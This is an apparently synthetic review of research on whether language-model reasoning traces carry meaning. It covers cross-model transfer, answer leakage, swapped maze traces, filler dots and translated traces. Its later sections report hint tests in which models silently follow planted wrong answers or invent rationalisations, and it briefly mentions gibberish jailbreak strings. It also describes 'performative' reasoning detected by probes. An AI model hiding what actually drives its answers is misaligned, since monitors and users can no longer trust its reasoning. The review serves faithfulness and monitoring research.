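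GPT-OSS-120B may write too little. Its traces are among the more concise in the comparison, and a strong model can leave out steps that a weak one needs. A complete terse trace may still lead other models to the answer, but the first half alone may not help them much. This would also fit the results of Pal and colleagues, whose receivers did well with the complete traces of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

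### Copying an answer or building on the work

A complete trace normally contains the answer, so answer leakage could account for much of the apparent success of transfer. Pal and colleagues also ran their tests with the answers left in, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. The small Nemotron model got 39% of the MedCalc-Bench questions right with complete traces from GPT-OSS-20B, and 26% after o4-mini removed the answers. With traces from each of the two largest models, removing the answers lowered its score by seven points. OpenThinker-7B did about as well with the answers removed as with them left in.

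Removing the sentence that states an answer doesn't always hide the answer. If a trace for the coat problem loses its last two sentences but keeps "120 / 0.8", the receiver only has to do one division. It would still be using partial work, but it would have to add very little.

*Reasoning that Travels* looks more closely at when transfer begins. Three models provided the traces (two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each, and GPT-OSS-20B), and four weaker models received them. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. They tested each prefix in two ways. In forced answering, they closed the reasoning at the end of the prefix, so the receiver had to answer without reasoning further. In free continuation, they left the reasoning open, so the receiver could continue reasoning before it answered.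 Each receiver made five attempts with each prefix, and its most common answer counted.

With the complete traces, the receivers were nearly as accurate as the providers. The average gap was less than half a percentage point on AIME problems and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. It was 3.6 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house and what each person owns. Without the traces, the receivers were far behind. SmolLM3-3B, for instance, solved 10% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, while the providers solved between 80% and 96%.

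The shorter prefixes show how different these successes were. The table gives the share of first correct answers that came before the trace stated the complete answer. The two methods gave very different results on AIME and ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Forced answering | Free continuation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. The four receivers also had almost identical accuracy at each prefix length, although their abilities differed greatly when they worked alone. Both findings suggest that the receivers were copying the answer from the trace.

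In free continuation, most receivers reached the right answer before it leaked. They could complete an unfinished derivation, which is what a shared milestone should make possible. The method for detecting leakage on AIME makes this result a little more secure, because it counts the answer as leaked as soon as the right number appears anywhere in the trace, even by coincidence. Such false positives would make leakage seem earlier than it was, which would lower the 88.1% figure and raise the 94.5% one.

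On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, receivers can often choose the right option from prior knowledge. Their forced answers differed in accuracy before they received any of the trace, and those differences persisted through much of it. A receiver's correct answer after the first tenth of a trace may therefore not depend on the trace at all.

ZebraLogic falls between the two. Its answers have many parts, so a trace can contain most of a solution but not all of it. At the receivers' first correct answer, the trace contained an average of 82.8% of the parts when the answer was forced, but only 37.7% in free continuation. Receivers allowed to keep reasoning can fill in the rest of the grid from a few entries.

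A model given another model's trace can succeed in three ways. It can copy an answer from the trace, which shows only that the answer is legible. It can build on partial work, which is evidence for shared milestones. Or it can solve the problem on its own, which is evidence for neither view, because the trace may have made no difference.

The researchers then looked at what sort of partial work had helped on AIME. They selected 494 prefixes after which a receiver first solved a problem it had failed without one, leaving out any that contained the answer. A language model labelled 235 of them as contributing an approach to the problem, 234 as contributing concrete progress in a derivation, and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 42.

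One prefix of the first kind concerned a game in which players remove one or four tokens. It gave a method for working out the losing positions from smaller ones but didn't compute them. A prefix of the second kind concerned three numbers that add up to 300. It simplified a long expression and derived the equation 100(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) − *abc* = 2,000,000. Anyone who knows algebra could continue from that line, whichever model wrote it.

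However, a count of first successes can include lucky ones, because a receiver has ten chances to succeed, one for each prefix. Suppose a receiver solves a certain problem in 30% of its attempts without a prefix. It will then get at least three of five attempts right about 16% of the time. If the prefixes had no effect and the attempts were independent, it would still have about an 83% chance of reaching that majority with at least one of the ten prefixes. Some of the 494 cases are probably lucky successes. The accuracy at each prefix length is better evidence, because it doesn't depend only on the receiver's best result. It generally rose as the prefixes became longer.

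Partial traces help much less when the problem is much too hard for the receiver. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, chose mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. On the problems that were too hard for all ten receivers, no receiver succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each receiver's own list of hard problems, which includes some that other receivers could solve, success rates ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. Some of these successes may not be due to the trace, since a model that has solved a problem once in eight attempts would sometimes solve it again without help.

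Receivers did better on programming, with success rates of up to 47.3% on problems too hard for any of them alone, but most of the programming prefixes already contained the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, which learned to reason partly from Qwen3-235B, gained no more from that model's prefixes than from those of other models.

These results conflict less with *Reasoning that Travels* than they seem to. A receiver may be able to solve a problem that it gets wrong in one vote, but it usually can't solve one that it fails at least seven times out of eight. It may fail on such a problem whatever steps it gets, like the overly weak provers that Setlur and colleagues describe, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the trace is a model-specific artifact.

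Agreement among receivers can be a sign of leakage. *Reasoning that Travels* tested whether a system could stop the provider early once several receivers gave the same answer. In forced answering on AIME, stopping at the first agreement among four receivers lowered accuracy by about 12 points compared with the provider, because early agreement was often wrong. Waiting until the receivers agreed at two prefixes in a row removed this loss, but 91.7% of those agreements came after the trace had stated the answer, when all the receivers could read it there.

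### Two models writing one trace

In all these experiments, the provider wrote for itself and the receiver took over once. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead had two models take turns adding to the same trace, and trained one of them to be a useful partner. During training, both were copies of the same small model. Reinforcement learning changed only one copy, and rewarded it mainly when the other copy went on to give the right answer. A larger model that took no part in training then replaced the unchanged copy.

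Only text passes between the two models. At each turn, a program converts the trace into ordinary characters and then into the tokens that the next model uses. This conversion would lose any private code that depended on one model's internal activations, but it could preserve a code made of words.

Liang and colleagues trained a model called Inkling-Small and paired it with larger models on 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. Pairing it with its larger relative, Inkling, raised the best accuracy at any setting from 78.1% to 81.6%. Models from other developers gained more. Kimi K2.6 improved by 11.5 percentage points, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra improved by 17.7 points with a medium amount of reasoning and 5.2 points with the full amount. Inkling-Small had never been paired with either of them before, so what it had learned was not specific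 to its own family.

Training seems to have been essential. In an earlier test with one attempt per puzzle, Inkling solved 72 of the 96 puzzles alone, 64 with an untrained Inkling-Small as its partner, and 73 with a trained one. The untrained partner's text apparently hindered Inkling.

A test with smaller models gave a similar result. Working alone, Qwen3-4B solved 96.9% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 89.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter partner that had learned to solve such problems by itself, and 96.1% with one trained to take turns. On logic questions, it solved 81.2% alone, 79.6% with the first partner and 82.8% with the second. To be a good partner, the small model had to learn to write something that another model could use, not just to solve problems itself, and even then the benefit was slight.

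Some exchanges look like shared milestones. In one, the models had to find the area of an octagon inside a square, which Qwen3-4B had got wrong on its own. Its partner wrote that the octagon is what remains after cutting off each corner, and Qwen3-4B then subtracted the four corners to get the correct answer, 729 − 162 = 567. Mistakes can pass from one model to the other in the same way. In a programming task, the partner supplied a faulty list of the words for tens, Qwen3-4B built on it, and the finished program spelled 99 as "eighty-nine". Liang and colleagues caution that such excerpts can't show that a particular sentence caused the outcome.

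The large gains with Kimi and Nemotron are also hard to interpret. When the two models took turns, the program ended the reasoning at a fixed limit and asked for an answer. A model working alone had to stop reasoning and begin its answer without being told. If it sometimes ran out of room before answering, part of the gain came from how the program ended the reasoning rather than from the partner's text. A run with an untrained partner would have helped separate these effects, but Liang and colleagues report one only for the Inkling and Qwen pairs.

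### Controls for a transfer test

To show that a receiver used a provider's reasoning, an experiment has to rule out other explanations, which takes at least four comparisons. None of these studies includes all of them.

The most obvious control is a baseline in which the receiver gets no trace. Other conditions should stay the same, including how much the receiver may write and how its reasoning ends. The experiment also has to remove the answer from the trace or use only prefixes that end before it. Removing the answer is harder to do well, because a trace may repeat it in several forms. Cutting the trace before the answer avoids this problem but loses any useful steps that come later.

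A third comparison gives the receiver a prefix from its own trace, because continuing from a prefix may lower the score no matter which model wrote it. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, Llama-8B's score fell from 47.76% to 42.18% with the first prefix from Llama-70B. Their program put that prefix after the question in the user's message, not in the receiver's reply. If Llama-8B had also fallen to 42% with its own prefix, the format would be the cause, whereas if it had stayed at 48%, the cause would be something about Llama-70B's text. The receiver's own prefixes should lead to a correct answer as often as the provider's do, or the comparison will confuse authorship with quality.

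The last comparison replaces the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. Meaningless filler helps some models, but irrelevant text can also distract. Li and Goyal come closest to this control in a separate test that interrupted a model's reasoning with part of its own trace for a different question. On problems that all 15 of their models could otherwise solve every time, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. Qwen3-1.7B still solved 98.4%, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, solved 33.4%. A relevant trace might contain useful information and still lower the score of a model this easily distracted.

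The table shows which comparisons the four main studies made.

| Study | No trace | Answer removed | Receiver's own text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by another model | Yes, its complete trace | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Reasoning that Travels* | Yes | Located but not removed | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, but the reasoning ended differently | No | For one model, paired with its own copy | No |

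In the last row's small own-text comparison, Inkling-Small solved 60.4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles both alone and when it took turns with an untrained copy of itself, so taking turns did not visibly lower its score.

The missing control matters most for interpreting the gains of weak receivers. OpenThinker-7B scored 18% on MedCalc-Bench with an empty trace, 44% with a trace from GPT-OSS-20B, and only 15% with one from the small Nemotron model, so having just any text about the patient was not enough to raise its score. But the two models' traces differed in length and style as well as in the quality of their reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences affected the score.

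## Does the meaning of the steps matter to the answer?

OpenThinker-7B may have done better with one provider's trace because of the reasoning in it, or only because of its form. The same uncertainty applies when a model uses its own trace. If training can make text useful regardless of its meaning, a trace could raise accuracy without containing any milestones, and its resemblance to the steps a person would write would be a coincidence.

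### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues make the best-known case for this view. They argue that a trace need not mean anything to its reader, and that any meaning it does have "may be accidental". Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they imitate how people write when they solve problems. A person may write "aha" after a sudden insight, but when DeepSeek-R1 writes it, the only difference for the next forward pass is one more token in the text. The researchers think even this accidental readability may fade as developers train models on rewards for correct answers. They want someone to verify the answer itself when users need to trust it.

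They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. Let T be the task and PA the added text, or "prompt augmentation". The addition helps if

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(*x*) is what the model writes after the text *x*, and Sol(*y*, T) means that *y* solves T. A reasoning model has in effect learned a function

PA = f(T, LLM)

which picks an addition that works for that task and that model. Nothing in the formula requires readable text. As a precedent, they point to strings of gibberish that make models ignore their safety training.

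The inequality means that the trace as a whole has a positive advantage. Half of a correct solution to the coat problem would satisfy it, and so would a row of dots that happened to help. The formula is therefore compatible with shared milestones. Traces are model-specific artifacts if f depends so much on the model that the best addition differs greatly from one model to the next. If the best addition depends mainly on the task, the same text should help many models, as it often did in the transfer experiments.

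Kambhampati and colleagues argue against the belief that the question and the trace together lead to the answer in a logical way that a user can follow. They exempt tool calls, the text that a model sends to outside programs, because those programs have to be able to interpret the calls, whose effects may be impossible to undo. They also exempt research into how intermediate tokens help the model itself.

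### Training on another maze's trace

It is hard to check every step of a trace written in ordinary language, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on traces with an exact meaning. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solved each maze while a program recorded its operations as the trace.

A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. It scores each cell by adding the number of steps from the start to the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to the closed list, and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it moves the goal to the closed list, it can retrace the path. In the record, "create 2 3 c1 c4" means that A* added the cell at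 (2, 3) to the open list, and that this cell is one step from the start and at least four from the goal.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from random weights, so mazes were their only training data. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, its A* trace and a correct path. For a new maze, the model had to write both the trace and the path. A checker replayed the trace and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. It also rejected any trace that led to a path other than the one the model gave.

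For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each example kept its correct path but had the A* trace of an unrelated maze with different walls, start and goal. The table gives the percentage of test mazes where each model found a correct path. Wilson and depth-first mazes have no loops, while drunkard's-walk mazes look more like caves.

| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
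|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct trace | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct trace | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces produced no traces that passed the checker. They still matched the models trained on correct traces, and did far better in the random-wall experiment. In a repeat with different starting weights, they again did better on random-wall mazes, scoring 86.8% compared with 64.9% for the models trained on correct traces.

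A swapped trace is clearly a model-specific artifact, because any other solver that followed it would be searching the wrong maze. It is also unlikely to work as memory for the model, because the trace had no connection with the maze in training, so training gave no benefit to recording intermediate results in it. Any work on the maze during the trace presumably stayed in the network's activations. The model could also use the path as memory, since it writes the path one step at a time.

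Swapped traces still contain information about mazes in general, such as which cells are neighbours and how far apart they are. Part of their benefit over training on paths alone may come from this extra training on how grids work.

Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and swapped traces in smaller training sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with only correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. In the mixed sets, the path follows from the trace in some examples but not in others, so the model can't learn a single way of producing the path.

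Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without making the traces more valid overall. The swapped Wilson model improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes but still produced no valid traces. The random-wall model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Before reinforcement learning, only about 10% of the random-wall model's invalid traces came with a correct path, across all five test sets. This suggests a stronger link between valid traces and correct paths than the paper describes, since it calls the link weak even at this stage. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 53%, though fewer traces were malformed by then, which may explain part of the change. So once the model had learned to search by the rules, its correct answers mostly depended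 on following them, until further training weakened that dependence.

The models also learned what a search looks like better than what it is for. A model trained on Wilson mazes solved only 5 of 100 problems in which the start and goal lay in open space, where A* needs almost no search. It often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this as a reason not to treat a long trace as a sign of a hard problem.

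### Work hidden behind dots

An older experiment shows how a model can compute while it writes text that carries no information. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a transformer lists of multi-digit numbers and asked whether any three of them have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify because their first digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their second digits (0 + 3 + 7) both sum to 10.

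On lists of twelve numbers, a model with 34 million parameters was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which was close to chance, and 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer. The dots give the network more positions to compute in parallel. At each dot, one layer can add a pair of numbers and the next can check for a third that completes the sum.

To learn to use the dots, the model needed training examples with the pair sums written out in a fixed order that matched the computation the dots allowed. These made up half of its training examples. When it trained on dots alone, they gave it no advantage. It also failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine training runs where the written steps depended on earlier results, as steps in ordinary reasoning do.

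Dots also can't serve as working memory, because they are the same whatever the network has computed. Even with many of them, a transformer can therefore solve only problems in the class TC⁰.

Pfau and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on standard questions with filler than when they answered immediately.

### Wrong steps in training pretrained models

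The maze and dot models were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained model has already learned what words normally mean. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether pretrained models also learn from wrong reasoning. One of their question sets, CoTemp QA, covers events that overlap in time, such as who else Morus Hasratyan worked for while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966.

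In a correct trace, the relation is "during" and the quoted fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace has a different relation and an irrelevant fact, such as a job that ended in 1960. Both traces are followed by the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly after each kind of training. MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reading-comprehension exercises.

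| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

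Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study as evidence that incorrect traces can outperform correct ones. Incorrect traces did better in three of the seven comparisons, but correct traces did better in the other four, including the one with the largest model.

A more serious problem is that traces of either kind raised accuracy by more than four points over answer-only training in just one case, Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO. There, incorrect traces produced about three quarters of the gain, and correct traces added another six points. In the other cases, the models did about as well or better without traces, so the results provide little evidence about what a trace must contain when a model needs one.

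The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. On CoTemp QA, the two small models trained on irrelevant facts still picked out the right passage 57% and 74% of the time, by the study's own measure. Bhambri and colleagues limit their conclusions to this type of question and to models of this size. They found that training on DeepSeek-R1's rambling traces worked best for all but one of their models, although human readers found those traces the hardest to follow.

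Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained models on long traces from reasoning models, with reflection, backtracking and checks. They found that the structure of the trace was critical, but the content of individual steps had little effect. Using incorrect solutions or deleting typical reasoning words from the traces barely changed performance.

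This kind of structure is probably meaningful in itself. If a check follows a result and a correction follows a failed check, the sequence makes sense as an argument even when the sums are wrong. A pretrained model can already do arithmetic, so it could learn from a faulty example when to check its work, then do the sums correctly in its own traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues' own test of a larger model also weakens the case from mazes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with more than twenty times the parameters of the maze models, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written in English sentences. The table again gives the percentage of correct paths.

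| Training text | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maze training | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct trace | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped trace | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model, so Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with those of the small models. But training on paths alone helped just as much, so the swapped traces added nothing, and on drunkard's-walk mazes they hurt performance. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and every correct path there came with a valid trace. Traces therefore clearly helped this model only when they were about the right maze. The results are preliminary, and Qwen3's earlier training may have included maze problems.

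### Changing the trace at run time

These experiments all changed the training text, so they show what a model can learn to do without, but not how an existing reasoning model uses the text it writes. Relying on the meaning of a swapped trace would not have helped the small maze models. A model whose traces were usually relevant during training might rely heavily on their meaning, even if different training could have produced a model that didn't.

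Li and Goyal's interruption test supports this distinction. Models lost accuracy when their reasoning was interrupted by part of their own trace for another question. A trace about the wrong problem did no harm in the small maze models trained on such traces, but it often misled models without that training.

Deleting text is a less informative test than changing a single number. Deletion removes the extra computation along with the meaning, whereas changing one number and leaving everything else in place keeps the amount of computation almost the same. The large losses that He and colleagues found after deleting whole traces therefore show that their models needed to write something, but not whether the meaning of what they wrote mattered.

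Both methods predate reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the text that was cut or changed.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied these tests to open reasoning models on 250 school mathematics problems, each in eleven languages. One test removed a third of the trace, and the other changed a number in its last sentence. The table gives the English results. The middle columns show the fall in accuracy in percentage points, and the last column shows how often the model answered with the false number.

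| Model | Last third removed | Number changed | Gave the false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43 | 74 | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32 | 22 | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26 | 16 | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 22 | 41 | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 17 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 22 | 2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gave the false number more than half the time, so its answer depended on what the last sentence said and not just on the trace's length. This is weak evidence that it followed the reasoning, because it could have copied the number. The altered carries in Zhu and colleagues' multiplication experiment are better evidence because they came in the middle of the calculation, but the model in that experiment was trained specifically on such calculations.

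A model that ignores a false number may still be using its trace. Suppose someone changed the end of the coat trace to "so the old price was 160". A careless reader would answer 160, while one who followed the division 120 / 0.8 would answer 150. Zhao and colleagues treat a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of greater faithfulness, but here the reader who relied more on the reasoning would be less affected by the error.

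The Qwen3 models rarely accepted the false number, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the test problems in training. But the models lost about 75 points when the last third of the trace was removed, even though a model that had memorized the answers should have coped without it. They may have needed the end of the derivation but still been able to reject one number that contradicted the rest. Or the sudden cut may have disrupted how they give an answer.

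Results also varied by language. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the false number 12% of the time in English, 43% in German and 61% in Thai. Apparently the same model can check its text closely in one language and copy from it in another, so a single figure for how much a model relies on its trace would be misleading.

Kambhampati and colleagues say that no theory connects the meaning of intermediate tokens with the answer, beyond the fact that the tokens change the answer's probability. Changing a number in the trace also works by changing that probability, but it makes more likely the particular wrong answer that a reader of the altered text would expect. Such a specific effect would be unexpected if the trace worked only as filler, or as a prompt addition unrelated to its ordinary meaning.

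### The same trace in another language

If the exact words of a trace carried a private code, rewording the trace should make it useless. Zhao and colleagues leave paraphrase to future work, but they test translated traces and traces from other languages, which change the wording even more than paraphrasing would.

They started each trace with a sentence in the language of the question, which usually made the models continue in that language. They then gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B a question in one language with a trace it had written for the same question in another, and had it answer directly. With traces in Chinese, its accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87%. With traces in Telugu, its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40%. Both good and bad effects of a trace therefore carried over into another language. Traces also worked more consistently between related languages, such as English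 and German.

The researchers also used Google Translate to put traces into English before exchanging them. Traces that the model had written in Swahili or Telugu usually became more useful. The translation program had no access to the model's internal activations and replaced nearly every word. This would preserve most of the text's ordinary meaning but hardly any code that depended on the choice of particular words.

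Answer leakage could account for much of this success, because Zhao and colleagues don't describe removing the final answers from the traces. But copying alone doesn't easily explain why translating the traces into English helped, since the translations should contain the same final number as the originals. The model seems to make better use of the same content in a language it knows well. Swahili traces led to 33% accuracy on English questions but only 26% on the Swahili questions for which the model had written them, so the language of the question mattered too. Wording therefore affects how well a model can use a trace, even if it isn't what makes the trace useful. To test whether the intermediate steps also remain useful after translation, researchers would have to translate only a prefix that ends before the answer and let the model continue from there.

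## Does the text follow what the model is computing?

A model that uses the ordinary meaning of its trace may also use things it never writes down. Researchers have looked for this by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. They have also compared the trace with what they can read from the model's internal activations.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a clue that points to one of the answers, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer when given the clue, the clue probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the clue.

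Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before there were reasoning models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they would, for instance, attribute an answer to an authority or arrange the right answers in a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cause.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including an opinion from the user, a visual pattern, and an answer planted in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of length doesn't explain the omissions. Some models wrote that they saw no hints in the question and then used one, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

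Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. It can also vary within one model. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

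The newest version of the test covers eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This made it less likely that a model took the hint only because it was stuck. The simple hint was a block of metadata that listed a wrong answer as the right one.

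All eleven models chose the wrong answer more often with this hint than without it. Dhoot and colleagues measured unacknowledged influence by taking the rate at which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracting the rate at which it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints was a poor predictor of how often it failed to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was in the middle of the group for omitting them, while GPT-5.5 omitted the most but followed a moderate number.

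The figure for GPT-5.5 is somewhat uncertain because Dhoot and colleagues don't say whether they had the commercial models' traces or only summaries, which could omit a hint that the trace mentioned. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them, so text written for users can leave out a great deal.

### What a missing hint leaves open

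A trace that omits one cause can still be accurate about the rest of the computation. Suppose the coat problem came with metadata that gave the answer as 150 dollars. A model that was about to answer 144 might then look for its mistake and write "120 is 80% of it" and "120 / 0.8 = 150". Under the hint test, this trace would be unfaithful because it doesn't mention the metadata. But both steps are correct, and the model may well have used the division to reach its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

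If the metadata gave 144 instead, a trace arguing for 144 would need a false step or a gap, because no sound argument leads to that answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 3 at several stages of its training and found that its traces sometimes showed this conflict and sometimes hid it. At one stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict and gave the planted answer anyway. One trace reads, "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". At the next stage, the model was more likely to look for a new argument for the planted answer and present it as its own insight. In one case, it reinterpreted a physics question to make the answer fit.

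Hint tests also work only if models follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests become less informative as models improve, because planted cues mislead better models less easily. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that this hasn't fully happened yet. But a test that plants a hint can't show how closely the text follows the computation when the prompt contains no hint.

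Studying this requires information from inside the network, which researchers often get with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would follow a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as another language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace did better. The activations therefore contained information about the hint's influence that the other model couldn't get from the text.

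### Deliberation after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to track the model's answer through the trace. They call reasoning performative when the text reads as deliberation but the model is already confident of an answer it hasn't written. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and these tend to require several steps.

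They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, at many points in each trace. The first was an attention probe, which weighted the activations for all the tokens up to that point and gave a probability for each option. The second was forced answering, this time on the model that had written the trace. The third was an outside reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question, the options and the text so far.

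The probe had to combine information from many tokens. On MMLU, the best attention probe for R1 predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the outside reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answer started with much lower accuracy, and all three methods improved gradually. To summarize this, Boppana and colleagues measure how much the other methods' rate of improvement differs from the reader's, averaged over the trace.

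| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The measure compares slopes, so 0.012 means that the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate, although the probe was still more accurate on GPQA-Diamond. For about 60% of those questions, the probe, the forced answer or both matched R1's final answer at the start. For GPT-OSS, about half of the gap remained on the harder questions, so the near-zero figure for R1 may not be typical.

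The probes were trained only on MMLU, and R1's probe was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, at 68%. This could make the gap there look smaller than it is, but forced answering, which doesn't use a probe, gave almost the same figure.

Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the instructions to the outside reader. It had to infer which answer the text favored or had settled on, without solving the question itself, and return "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. Merely discussing an option didn't count. Such a reader can't identify an answer at the start of a trace, however accurate the text is, whereas the probe and the forced answer draw on information already in the model. A reader allowed to solve the questions would probably have predicted many of R1's answers to the easy ones before the trace began. So the experiment shows that the text states an answer later than the model could give it, but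 not that a reader able to solve the question would fail to predict that answer.

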